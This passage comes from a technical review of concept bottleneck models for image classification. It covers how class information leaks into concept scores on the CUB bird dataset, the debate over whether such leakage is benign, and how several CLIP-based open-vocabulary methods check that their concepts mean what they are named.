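Models trained on the species-level labels typically match about 95% of them. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can only get far above 82% by recognising the species, because a faithful reading of each photograph would match fewer of the labels. That is a little too strong, because where the worker made a mistake, the species-level label may be correct, and an accurate reading of the photograph would match it. But no model can read a bird's leg colour from a photograph in which a branch hides its legs.

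They then trained classifiers on only the 112 true labels for each photograph, without the image. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Higher accuracy is possible because the labels are noisy and record only yes or no, while a photograph may show exactly how long a bill is. The classifiers also had labels from only 4,796 training photographs, about 24 per species. Saralajew and colleagues call the figure the centre of a reference band, and results well above it need another explanation.

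This is partly because some models bypass their scores. A concept embedding model computes a visible score from each concept's vector, but its final classifier uses the vectors. With labels for individual photographs, such a model reached 67.5% accuracy. A linear classifier given only its concept scores reached 52.2%, and one given the vectors reached 68.6%. The information missing from the scores was in the vectors, which the model's explanation doesn't show.

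An ordinary joint model has no such vectors. It reached 72.6% with species-level labels, and its scores alone supported 69.0%. Rounding those scores to yes or no lowered the 69.0% only to 68.5%. Rounding worked on the four groups but does almost nothing here, because 112 yes-or-no answers that follow the species together encode the species.

### Four routes into the scores

Saralajew and colleagues identify four features of a model's design that can let class information into its scores:

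1. **The area each score depends on.** Most image networks compute every score from the whole photograph. The "red wing" score can therefore depend on the head, or on the reeds behind the bird.
2. **A shared image vector.** All concepts usually read the same vector, which favours features that help with many concepts at once. Cues to the species are such features.
3. **The length of that vector.** If a score is an inner product, an image vector twice as long doubles every score, even though it points in the same direction. The length can then carry information that belongs to no single concept.
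4. **Training on the class.** In joint training, the class loss adjusts the concept layer directly.

They tested the routes by varying one design and measuring how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the final concept scores. For the first route, they used BagNets, networks whose features each depend on a small square of the image. All the models below learned from species-level labels.

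| Area | Image vector | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Separate | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Separate | Concepts and class | 70.6% | 55.0% |
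| Whole image | Shared | Concepts only | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Shared | Concepts only | 77.2% | 20.6% |

There is good evidence for the first and fourth routes. Restricting each score to a small patch lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about five. Adding the class loss raised species accuracy by 12 points but lowered concept accuracy by 20, as expected if training turned the scores into species detectors.

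The other two routes have weaker support. Sharing the image vector lowered species accuracy, and Saralajew and colleagues conclude that this design needs separate vectors to produce usable scores. Removing the influence of vector length from a standard model cut accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. But every model in the table also ignores length, and the first still reached 72.1%, so scores can identify the species very well without length information.

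The 42.8% for 33-pixel patches looks close to the 37.5% that the true labels support. That agreement depends partly on patch size, since 17-pixel patches give 32.0%, which is about as close to 37.5% but below it. When the 33-pixel model learned from the labels of individual photographs instead, its scores supported only 25.2%.

Small patches don't guarantee that a score depends on the right part of the bird either. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the patch that produced each score was near the part the concept names. With species-level labels, this was true for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts and 1% of tail concepts. The model relied mostly on heads, which distinguish species well. With labels for each photograph, the figures were 59%, 46% and 8%.

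They also blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. This lowered the concept embedding model's score for that concept by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring a random area lowered it about half as much. Although the concept scores barely changed, blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The species-level labels probably contributed to the small drop in the score, because they mark a wing as red even when it is out of view.

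### What carries over to models built on CLIP

These models all learned their concepts from human labels, and none uses CLIP scores. We therefore can't tell from the patch and blurring results how much CLIP's scores would change.

The findings about the labels apply fully to CLIP-based models, because they concern the dataset. Any model that matches 95% of the species-level labels has probably inferred attributes that weren't visible in the image. Some of the routes by which extra information enters the scores also exist in these models. CLIP computes one vector from the whole image, and every concept score depends on that vector. Cosine similarity does remove the effect of vector length, at least in models that use the similarities directly. Most CLIP-based models don't train their concept layer on the class, but class information can still enter through means such as VLG-CBM's class-specific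 lists or a learned mask.

The supervised model with the high Clarity score classified 77.5% of CUB photographs correctly, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the audit's reference accuracy of 37.5%. Panousis and Marcos used all 312 attributes, while the audit used the usual 112. The rare attributes missing from the shorter list can be especially good clues to a species, so the full list may support much more than 37.5%. The audit also set aside 1,000 photographs for validation, which left less data for training, and the published accuracies may come from different splits. Still, the extra attributes and data would have to double the reference accuracy to account for 77.5%. Neither study tested this, but together they make it seem likely that even this model uses more information than the attributes express. Its learned mask is one plausible source of the extra information. Training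 the audit's classifiers on all 312 labels, with the same split as the Clarity models, would test whether the attributes alone can account for the model's accuracy.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that extra information is often necessary. Suppose a concept list for birds covers colours but not tail shape, and ravens and crows have the same colours. A model that uses only the listed concepts has to guess between the two birds. It can do better only if the concept scores also pass some unnamed information about the tail to the final classifier. He considers such incomplete lists normal because people rarely know in advance every concept a task will need.

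He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. These conditions assume that each concept's representation has two parts: C̄ᵢ, which a correction overwrites, and a remainder Rᵢ, which it leaves unchanged.

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders together contain whatever the image X reveals about the class Y beyond the true concepts C.
- **Localization:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where the subscript −i means all the other concepts. The part that a correction overwrites adds as much about the class as the true concept would, so the concept's own information isn't hidden elsewhere.

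In the raven example, information about the tail belongs in R. If a birder corrects the wing colour, the model should use the new colour and keep the information about the tail.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to training. It replaces every concept with its true value, runs the final classifier and measures the class error:

L_int = average of L(f(g(x | C := c)), y).

Here g(x | C := c) is the representation of image x after the corrections, f is the final classifier and L is the usual class loss. If corrections change only the C̄ parts, the lowest loss that any classifier can reach is

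H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The first term depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by raising the second term, sufficiency. The proof can't establish localization because it assumes it from the start. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localization emerges because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from the place where corrections appear is simpler than storing it a second time. This hypothesis has some experimental support.

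His main experiment uses CUB with only 22 of the 112 attributes. One model, trained with the new term, has a unit for each attribute and 500 more units without names. He compares it with an independent model, which has little leakage because its final classifier learned from true labels.

| | With 500 unnamed units | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Class accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept AUC | 0.937 | 0.939 |

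The leaky model was far more accurate and detected the concepts about equally well. Correcting its concepts also improved it, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected. Without the new term, corrections didn't help the leaky model.

He also compared the five concepts with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky model shared 4.31 of its top five with the independent model. Two independent models trained from different random seeds shared 4.45, and the leaky model without the new term shared only 2.01. He concludes that the well-trained leaky model uses the concepts much as the model that researchers consider interpretable does.

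However, the comparison leaves out the hundreds of smaller weights. If five concepts contribute 2 points each to a class score and 500 unnamed units contribute 0.05 each, the concepts supply 10 points and the unnamed units 25. Judging by the accuracies, the unnamed units seem to matter a great deal, since the leaky model must be right on at least 49% of the photographs that the independent model gets wrong. Measuring each concept's share of the total contribution would show how much of a prediction a reader can follow.

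The CUB audit also makes the concept AUC less reassuring, because both models were trained and tested on species-level labels, and corrections inserted the same labels. Correcting a hidden wing's color to red gives the model information about the species, which will tend to improve its prediction whether or not the model has linked the concept to wings.

### What the two sides dispute

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega state the opposing view in the title of their 2025 paper, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. By Espinosa Zarlenga's account, they and other critics hold that a model can predict concepts accurately without having an effective bottleneck. If its representations carry extra information, correcting a concept may disturb that information unpredictably, and a reader can't reconstruct the model's reasoning from the concept scores. Some critics add that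 leakage encourages models to learn shortcuts that fail on new kinds of data. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this last concern legitimate but regards it as a problem with neural networks in general.

The experiments support his view on corrections, since leaky models can respond well to them if training prepares them for it. But the critics are also right that leakage can interfere with corrections, and it does in several of his own models before he adds the new term.

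Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This seems mistaken, because the concept scores still account completely for what such a model predicts, even if they can't explain the correct answer. For example, the model may be unable to tell a raven from a crow, but a reader can see from the scores that the two species are tied. A leaky model picks the raven correctly, but the listed concepts don't explain why.

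The dispute is largely about what the bottleneck is for. If it is meant to show everything a prediction depends on, any leakage defeats that purpose, but some leakage is worth having if the goal is an accurate classifier that gives partial reasons and accepts corrections. Saralajew and colleagues agree that leakage can be harmless when concepts are missing, but they want researchers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

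Even if we accept the defence, it doesn't cover a "red wing" score that responds to reeds. Localization requires the part that a correction overwrites to behave like the true concept, with any extra information kept in a separate part. Most models built on CLIP have only one number per concept, so correcting a score erases whatever else it carried. Espinosa Zarlenga found this on animal photographs with 9 of 85 attributes. Joint models with one number per concept, trained with the new term, started out more accurate than the independent model but lost accuracy as he corrected their concepts.

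He still believes his argument applies most strongly to models with automatically generated concepts, because their lists are always incomplete. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 143 such concepts, the new term again made models that keep extra information separate respond well to corrections. But the "true" values in that test came from pretrained models. If those models mark a boat wherever there is water, a classifier can respond perfectly to every correction and still treat water as a boat.

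## Can a model keep an open vocabulary and stay interpretable?

So far, a model can do both only in part. Human labels for some of the training images can make concept scores much more accurate, but only for the concepts that people labelled. Other methods work for any phrase or accept new classes after training, and most of them stay fairly close to CLIP's class accuracy. Their designers have tested the meaning of the concepts much less thoroughly than the accuracy.

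### Screening the vocabulary before training

A designer who can choose any phrase also has to decide which phrases to leave out. Tapli and colleagues, who proposed the ReLU layer, also offer a way to compare concept lists before training a model. They assume that with a suitable list, a few concepts will stand out for each image, and that with an unsuitable one, the scores will be much the same. The calculation has four steps:

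1. Compute the similarity between an image and every concept on the list. Standardise it by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation over the training data.
2. Keep the 100 highest scores c₁, …, c₁₀₀.
3. Turn them into shares that add up to 1: pⱼ = exp(cⱼ) / Σ exp(cᵢ).
4. Compute the entropy H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ and average it over all images.

With three concepts instead of 100, the scores (2, 0, 0) give shares of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 and an entropy of 0.67. Three equal scores give the maximum entropy of 1.10, and the maximum for 100 concepts is 4.61. Lower entropy is better. A second version of the measure averages the scores over each class before step 2.

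The table shows the results for two encoders. The relevant concepts came from GPT-3 for ImageNet100 and Places365, and from the human attribute list for CUB.

| Dataset | Encoder | Relevant concepts | Roman law | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | SAIL | 3.660 | 4.504 | 4.565 |
| ImageNet100 | CLIP | 4.479 | 4.480 | 4.555 |
| CUB | SAIL | 4.305 | 4.491 | 4.553 |
| CUB | CLIP | 4.456 | 4.422 | 4.542 |
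| Places365 | SAIL | 3.077 | 4.505 | 4.566 |
| Places365 | CLIP | 4.482 | 4.472 | 4.557 |

With SAIL, the measure separates the lists of relevant and irrelevant concepts well. An entropy of 3.66 corresponds to about 39 equally strong concepts, and 4.50 to about 90. With CLIP, terms from Roman law score as well as the relevant concepts on ImageNet100 and better than them on the other two datasets. Tapli and colleagues say the measure separates relevant from irrelevant concepts with every encoder they tried, but this isn't true of their own CLIP results. That matters because most open-vocabulary models use CLIP.

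The length of a list can also affect its entropy. The CUB list has a few hundred concepts, so its top 100 include many middling scores, while the top 100 of 2,500 random strings are all high and closer together. If the scores in both lists followed the same normal distribution, the entropy would be about 4.42 for 370 concepts and about 4.51 for 2,500, whatever the words meant. Length could therefore explain part of the difference on CUB.

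Tapli and colleagues also mixed CUB attributes with random words, which made up 25% of the list, and removed concepts one at a time to lower the entropy. They report that 17.9% of the removed concepts were random words, compared with 13.7% when they removed concepts at random. The second figure is puzzling, since random removal should pick random words about 25% of the time. If the percentages mean what they appear to, even the entropy-guided method removed fewer random words than expected by chance.

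The entropy also doesn't show when a concept responds to the wrong thing. If CLIP gives "red wing" a high score for every bird photographed among reeds, the entropy may even fall, because the concept stands out in those images.

### Correcting the scores with some human labels

Selvaraj and colleagues keep CLIP fixed and add a correction to its scores:

concept scores = CLIP similarities + (average patch vector) × W.

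CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into patches and computes a vector for each. The correction uses the average of these vectors, and the matrix W has one column per concept. Training adjusts W and the final classifier together, with three losses:

- The concept loss compares the scores with human labels, for the photographs that have them.
- The class loss rewards correct predictions of the species.
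- The contrastive loss takes two photographs of each species in a batch. It is low when their lists of concept scores are similar to each other and different from those of other species.

The contrastive loss extends the effect of the human labels to photographs that have none. On CUB, human labels covered nine photographs per species, or 30% of the total, which is still 1,800 photographs and more than half a million yes-or-no answers. AwA2 and RIVAL needed only 1.4% and 0.1% of their labels.

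| Dataset | Concept accuracy, CLIP | Concept accuracy, corrected | Class accuracy, CLIP | Class accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 24.4% | 63.5% | 75.8% | 81.5% |
| AwA2 | 49.0% | 81.1% | 90.1% | 93.2% |
| RIVAL | 58.9% | 77.5% | 95.6% | 98.5% |

Class accuracy rose along with the concept scores. On CUB, the corrected model beat a classifier with no concept layer, which reached 79.2%, though the information from the patch vectors may have helped.

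The method also worked on white blood cells, using a vision-language encoder made for pathology and half of the available labels. Accuracy at predicting 31 attributes of cell shape and structure rose from 42.6% to 64.2%. A predictor with no concept layer reached 66.1%.

Selvaraj and colleagues also fine-tuned LaBo with the same human labels. Its class accuracy was similar to that of the model with the added correction, but the corrected model predicted concepts more accurately, especially when labels were scarce. As with the matched pair on CUB, a designer could not have used class accuracy to choose between the two models.

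However, the contrastive loss penalises differences between photographs of the same species, so it encourages scores that follow the species, which was already CLIP's main fault. An oriole whose tail is outside the frame should get a lower score for "long tail" than one whose tail is visible, but this loss pushes the two scores together. The spread of scores within a species fell from 0.19 to 0.08, which Selvaraj and colleagues count as an improvement. The concept loss works against this narrowing on photographs where people recorded different attributes, but most of the CUB photographs have no labels in training. Repeating the test of Kazmierczak and colleagues with orioles that do and don't show their tails would reveal which effect is stronger.

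The correction also limits the vocabulary. A birder can still type in a new concept, but W has no column for it, so the model has only CLIP's uncorrected score until someone labels examples. Using clarity as a training signal would have the same limitation, because clarity also requires human concept labels.

### Using only the part of the score that comes from the right place

Kazmierczak and colleagues try to improve CLIP's scores for any phrase. Their method starts from the fact that a CLIP similarity is approximately a sum of many small contributions, each from one image patch and one attention head, a component that gathers information from the patches. Some heads tend to respond where the concept appears, and others respond to its surroundings.

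To tell them apart, the method uses images in which people have outlined the concept. It filters out isolated spikes from each head's map of contributions, marks the patches with above-average values, and uses the Jaccard index to measure how well they overlap with the outline. The head then gets the weight

w = average of (1 − exp(−α × overlap)),

where α is a setting chosen by the designer. With α = 2, a head with an overlap of 0.5 on every image would get a weight of 0.63, and one with an overlap of 0.05 would get 0.10. The new concept score adds up the contributions after multiplying each by its head's weight.

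The weights belong to heads, so they work for any phrase, including one that nobody outlined. The method therefore keeps the open vocabulary after calibration, though someone has to provide outlines first.

Class accuracy fell slightly, from 65.1% to 64.9% on CUB, from 74.7% to 74.3% on MonumAI and from 73.6% to 72.8% on ImageNet. The concept maps on ImageNet matched the human outlines slightly better, with average overlap rising from 46.2% to 47.7%.

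But the improvement in detecting concepts was also small. When Kazmierczak and colleagues tested within a single species, the AUC on CUB was still only 0.533, and a rival method reached 0.532. CLIP's score on these birds apparently still measures mostly the species. They acknowledge that they did not fully separate the object from its context, partly because one head can respond to both.

### Taking the concepts from the trained network

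One can also give up choosing the concepts and look for those a network has already learned. De Santis and colleagues do this for any image classifier, in five steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder breaks the network's image vectors into directions. The procedure drops directions that are rarely active, as long as doing so hardly affects the classifier.
2. For each direction, GPT-4.1 receives ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. It proposes a name, which may not be a class name. The procedure then merges concepts whose names mean nearly the same thing.
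3. GPT-4.1 labels up to 1,000 images per concept, in grids of 25. Half are images that activate the direction. Of the others, half are random and half resemble the active ones.
4. A new concept layer learns from these labels and ignores every pair of image and concept that has no label.
5. A sparse linear classifier learns to predict the class.

De Santis and colleagues train a new concept layer, even though the autoencoder already gives a score for each direction, because they treat a direction's name as a hypothesis about what it responds to. If GPT-4.1 looks at ten images of birds in flight and calls the direction "white wing", the original score will still respond to flight. The new layer at least learns from labels produced by asking about white wings.

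With about five contributing concepts, the model loses 3 points of accuracy on CUB compared with the original network, 4 on ImageNet and 6.6 on ISIC2018, a set of skin lesion images. VLG-CBM with complete labels loses 7.6 points on CUB and 14.8 on ISIC2018. Part of the difference on skin lesions may come from VLG-CBM's vocabulary, because a language model suggested concepts for it that photographs can't show, such as "warm to the touch".

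The concept layer also predicts its own concepts well, with an AUC of 0.90 on CUB, against 0.62 for VLG-CBM. But the two models use different concepts, and their labels come from different sources, GPT-4.1 for the first and Grounding DINO for VLG-CBM. De Santis and colleagues say that a high AUC shows only that the labels are consistent and learnable. The test images also seem to come from the same selection as the training images, so the positive examples are probably clearer than ordinary photographs.

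The procedure can go wrong when naming concepts. For example, several concepts for a common type of mole refer to skin tone. De Santis and colleagues think that the highlighting in the second step changed how the surrounding skin looked, and that GPT-4.1 described this effect.

As with Rao and colleagues' method, users can't choose the vocabulary, so a dermatologist may find no direction for a sign such as the blue whitish veil. But the last three steps don't strictly require a discovered concept, so she could supply the phrase herself, have GPT-4.1 label images for it and train a unit on the answers. Choosing the images would be difficult, because a rare sign might hardly appear in a random sample of 1,000. The price would not be an obstacle, since labelling costs about $0.14 per concept and naming another $0.02, or roughly $420 for the entire ImageNet vocabulary of 2,648 concepts.

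Unlike a chosen list, discovered concepts may also include something useful that experts don't know. De Santis and colleagues cite work in which researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

### Adding concepts after training

OpenCBM (2024) and Flexible CBM (2026) let users change a trained model's concepts. Suppose a birder adds "forked tail" to such a model. If the designer refits the weights so that every class score stays the same, the new concept only redescribes a decision the model had already made. With enough concepts, a linear model allows this for almost any vocabulary, even one unrelated to birds. If the new score changes some of the predictions, it has become part of the decision, though it still may not measure forked tails.

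Selvaraj and colleagues report a case of the second kind, in which their corrected model often confused California gulls with Western gulls and common terns with Arctic terns. The human attribute labels for the two species in each pair were nearly identical on average, so the attribute list was too short to separate them. The researchers added 32 of LaBo's phrases for each of the four species, raising the total from 312 concepts to 440, and trained an extra classifier on the new scores.

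Errors on California gulls fell from 27 of 30 photographs to 14, and on common terns from 21 of 30 to 11. Accuracy over all species rose from 81.5% to 82.6%. The added phrases therefore affected the decisions. But their scores are uncorrected CLIP similarities, and nobody compared them with human labels. Even with random phrases, an extra classifier with 128 inputs might separate four species almost as well. Selvaraj and colleagues also chose the four species based on errors on the test images and measured the improvement on the same images, which makes it look larger than it would be on new ones.

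### New classes with a fixed list of concepts

Two methods introduced as open-vocabulary in 2026 have an open list of classes but a fixed set of concepts. After training, a user can add a class, such as a new species, by typing in its name.

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use one concept layer for images and another for text. OWLv2, an object detector that accepts text queries, supplies yes-or-no concept labels for the training images. A language model measures how closely each concept relates to the text, such as the class name. Both layers learn to reproduce these labels and, with less weight, to classify correctly. To compare an image with a class, the model sets all negative scores to zero and computes

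class score = exp(τ) × (sum of the five largest products Iⱼ × Tⱼ) / (‖I‖ × ‖T‖),

where I is the image's list of concept scores, T is the list for the class name, and τ is a learned number.

For example, suppose an image scores (2, −1, 1) on "red wing", "white belly" and "hooked bill", and a species name scores (1, 2, −1). Setting the negatives to zero gives (2, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0). The products are 2, 0 and 0, and both lists have length √5, so the score before the factor exp(τ) is 2/5 = 0.4, all of it from "red wing". If the negatives had been kept, "white belly" and "hooked bill" would both have counted against the species.

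When Shi and colleagues trained the two layers on each dataset, accuracy averaged 3.94 points below a linear probe on CLIP across seven datasets. For the zero-shot version, they trained once on captioned images with a general list of 15,000 concepts, then tested the model on new datasets. Its accuracy averaged 9.84 points below CLIP's, but the gap on CUB was 26 points (36.3% against 62.3%). They suggest that the general list lacks many of the details that distinguish bird species. The zero-shot version also uses all the positive products instead of the top five, so its explanations are harder to read in full.

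Human reviewers checked 453 pairs of images and concepts. They agreed with 90.7% of the labels where OWLv2 had marked a concept as present. OWLv2 looks only for concepts on the list for an image's class, so the reviewers also examined high-scoring concepts from outside that list. They found 72.9% of these in the picture, which is direct human evidence that many of the scores are correct, but more than a quarter of the concepts were absent.

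For 60 CUB concepts, GPT-4o compared the highest-scoring images with random ones and identified the high-scoring group 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This test can't distinguish a "red wing" unit from one that detects a species with red wings, because both would select the same photographs.

When Shi and colleagues intervened by raising the score of every concept labelled as present, accuracy on CUB rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. When they shuffled which labels belonged to which concepts, it dropped to 53.5%. They conclude that the gain depends on the match between concepts and their names. But the labels apparently come from OWLv2, which searches only for the true class's concepts. Raising those scores therefore gives the model information about which class's list the image belongs to, and shuffling removes that information. The gain could occur even if the units detected classes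 instead of concepts. Repeating the experiment with labels from a search for every concept would settle this.

Detector labels also limit which concepts the image layer can learn. Shi and colleagues gave OWLv2 pairs of phrases such as "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" and "dog resting beside a frisbee", only one of which described the image. OWLv2 ranked the correct phrase higher 53.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 82.6%, although it had also helped write the phrases.

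### When the same prediction allows many explanations

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, stay closer to CLIP itself. They give each concept a direction aⱼ in CLIP's vector space, starting from the text vector of its name. For an image vector v and the text vector t of a class, the class score is

Σ (v · aⱼ)(t · aⱼ) = vᵀAAᵀt,

where the columns of A are the concept directions. Each product is one concept's contribution. Training adjusts A to keep the directions close to their original text vectors and to make the predictions match CLIP's. A number λ sets the weight on matching CLIP.

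The method scores within about one point of CLIP on four of five datasets, measured by the harmonic mean of accuracy on classes seen in training and accuracy on unseen classes. On the full ImageNet, it scores about five points below CLIP.

The contributions really do add up to the score that decides the class. But if AAᵀ is the identity matrix, the score is simply v · t, CLIP's own similarity, whatever the concepts are called. Take an image vector (0.8, 0.6) and a class vector (1, 0), which have a similarity of 0.8. Two arbitrary directions, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), give the contributions

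0.96 × 0.6 = 0.576 and (−0.28) × (−0.8) = 0.224,

which also add up to 0.8. Any other pair of perpendicular directions of length one would give the same total with a different explanation. One could name these two "red wing" and "white belly". The second would then support the class because both the image and the class score negatively on it, a case that Shi and colleagues avoid by removing negative scores.

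A large set of random directions also makes AAᵀ roughly proportional to the identity matrix, and the vocabularies here contain thousands of concepts. Accuracy close to CLIP's is therefore weak evidence that the concept names matter. Ozdemir and colleagues don't report a test with random concepts.

Their experiment with λ shows flexibility at work, since it measures what the model gains when its concepts may drift from their names. These are the results on ImageNet100, where CLIP itself scores 0.693:

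| λ, the weight on matching CLIP | Harmonic mean of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.358 |
| 0.1 | 0.630 |
| 1 | 0.682 |
| 10 | 0.695 |
| 100 | 0.692 |

With λ = 1, the explanation for a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, begins with "a vibrant blue color" and "a blue body". With λ = 100, it begins with "a whiptail lizard" and also includes "a radiator cap" and "a corset". Accuracy on ImageNet100 is only about one point higher with λ = 100, so a designer loses little accuracy by choosing the more sensible concepts. However, this judgement of the concepts rests on example images. Having people check the concepts at each value of λ would show how quickly they lose their meaning.

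Even with the better setting, explanations include concepts that aren't in the picture. For example, the explanation for a photograph of the sea lists "a hammock" and "a paddleboard". The top concepts averaged over nine photographs of cardinals include "a pack of dholes" (wild dogs).

Ozdemir and colleagues also tested where in the image a concept responds, but only for two concepts and one species, the indigo bunting. The strongest response to "a blue-gray body" fell on the bird in 96.7% of the photographs, compared with 1.7% for "a red face", which the bird lacks. Because the outlines cover the whole bird, the test shows that "a blue-gray body" responds to the bird, but not that it picks out the body.

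### An unnamed channel for what the concepts miss

Some models add unnamed numbers beside the concept scores. The residual connection of Yuksekgonul and colleagues is an early version, and Hybrid CBM (2025) also adds a channel for what the named concepts miss. If u stands for the unnamed numbers, the class scores become

Ws + Ru,

where W weights the concepts and R weights the channel.

The channel u can carry information that the concepts miss, so the model no longer has to encode information about a raven's tail in its score for "black wing". But the class loss alone doesn't restrict the channel to missing information. If u identifies the species more easily than the concepts do, the model may rely on it entirely.

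Tapli and colleagues object that part of the prediction then no longer depends on anything a person can read. If the concepts score "crow" one point higher than "raven" and the channel scores "raven" three points higher than "crow", the model predicts a raven even though the only readable part of its explanation supports "crow".

The simplest way to see how much passes through the channel is to turn it off and measure the loss of accuracy, but this can be misleading. Shi and colleagues ran a similar test on named concepts, removing those that OWLv2 had not looked for in each image from one version of their ImageNet model. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, but 30.6% of the predictions changed, because new correct answers offset many of the new errors. A report on an unnamed channel should therefore give both the accuracy and the share of predictions that change when the channel is turned off.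 Debot and Marra (2025) studied how to quantify the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in such models.

### Testing the vocabulary itself

The checks on meaning differ as much as the methods do:

| Method | What users can choose | Class accuracy | Main check on the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapli and colleagues, entropy | Any concept list | No direct cost | Nonsense vocabularies |
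| Selvaraj and colleagues | Concepts with some human labels | 2 points above a classifier without concepts on CUB | Human labels |
| Kazmierczak and colleagues | Any concept | Less than 1 point below raw CLIP scores | Part labels and outlines |
| De Santis and colleagues | Nothing, the network supplies the concepts | 3 to 7 points below the original network | Random phrases, GPT-4.1 labels |
| Shi and colleagues | New classes | 4 points below CLIP when adapted, 10 in zero-shot use | 453 human judgements |
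| Ozdemir and colleagues | New classes | Up to 5 points below CLIP | Outlines, for two concepts |

None of the main experiments on these methods varies the size or openness of the vocabulary while measuring whether the concepts are correct. Selvaraj and colleagues come closest by extending the vocabulary from 312 to 440 concepts, but they report only class accuracy. Ozdemir and colleagues merge the bird vocabulary with ImageNet's much larger one, which is probably why the concept "dholes" was used to describe a cardinal. They don't compare the explanations with those from the smaller vocabulary.

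An automatically generated vocabulary also varies by chance. Shi and colleagues generated concepts for CIFAR-100 five times with the same prompts. After they matched phrases with similar meanings, the overlap between two lists averaged only 0.48, where 1 would mean that every concept had a match. Two models built the same way could therefore explain the same picture differently because the language model had generated different concepts. If one list produced more accurate concepts than another, researchers could not tell from a single run whether its size or chance was responsible.

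The missing experiment could be done with a modest number of human judgements. Concept precision depends only on the concepts a model marks as active, so people would judge only those instead of labelling every image for thousands of concepts. With five active concepts per image and 200 images, each vocabulary needs 1,000 judgements. That is about twice the number Shi and colleagues collected, and enough to estimate precision to within roughly three percentage points. Testing several generated vocabularies at each of three sizes would take perhaps 10,000 judgements, far fewer than the half a million labels used for the corrected CUB model.
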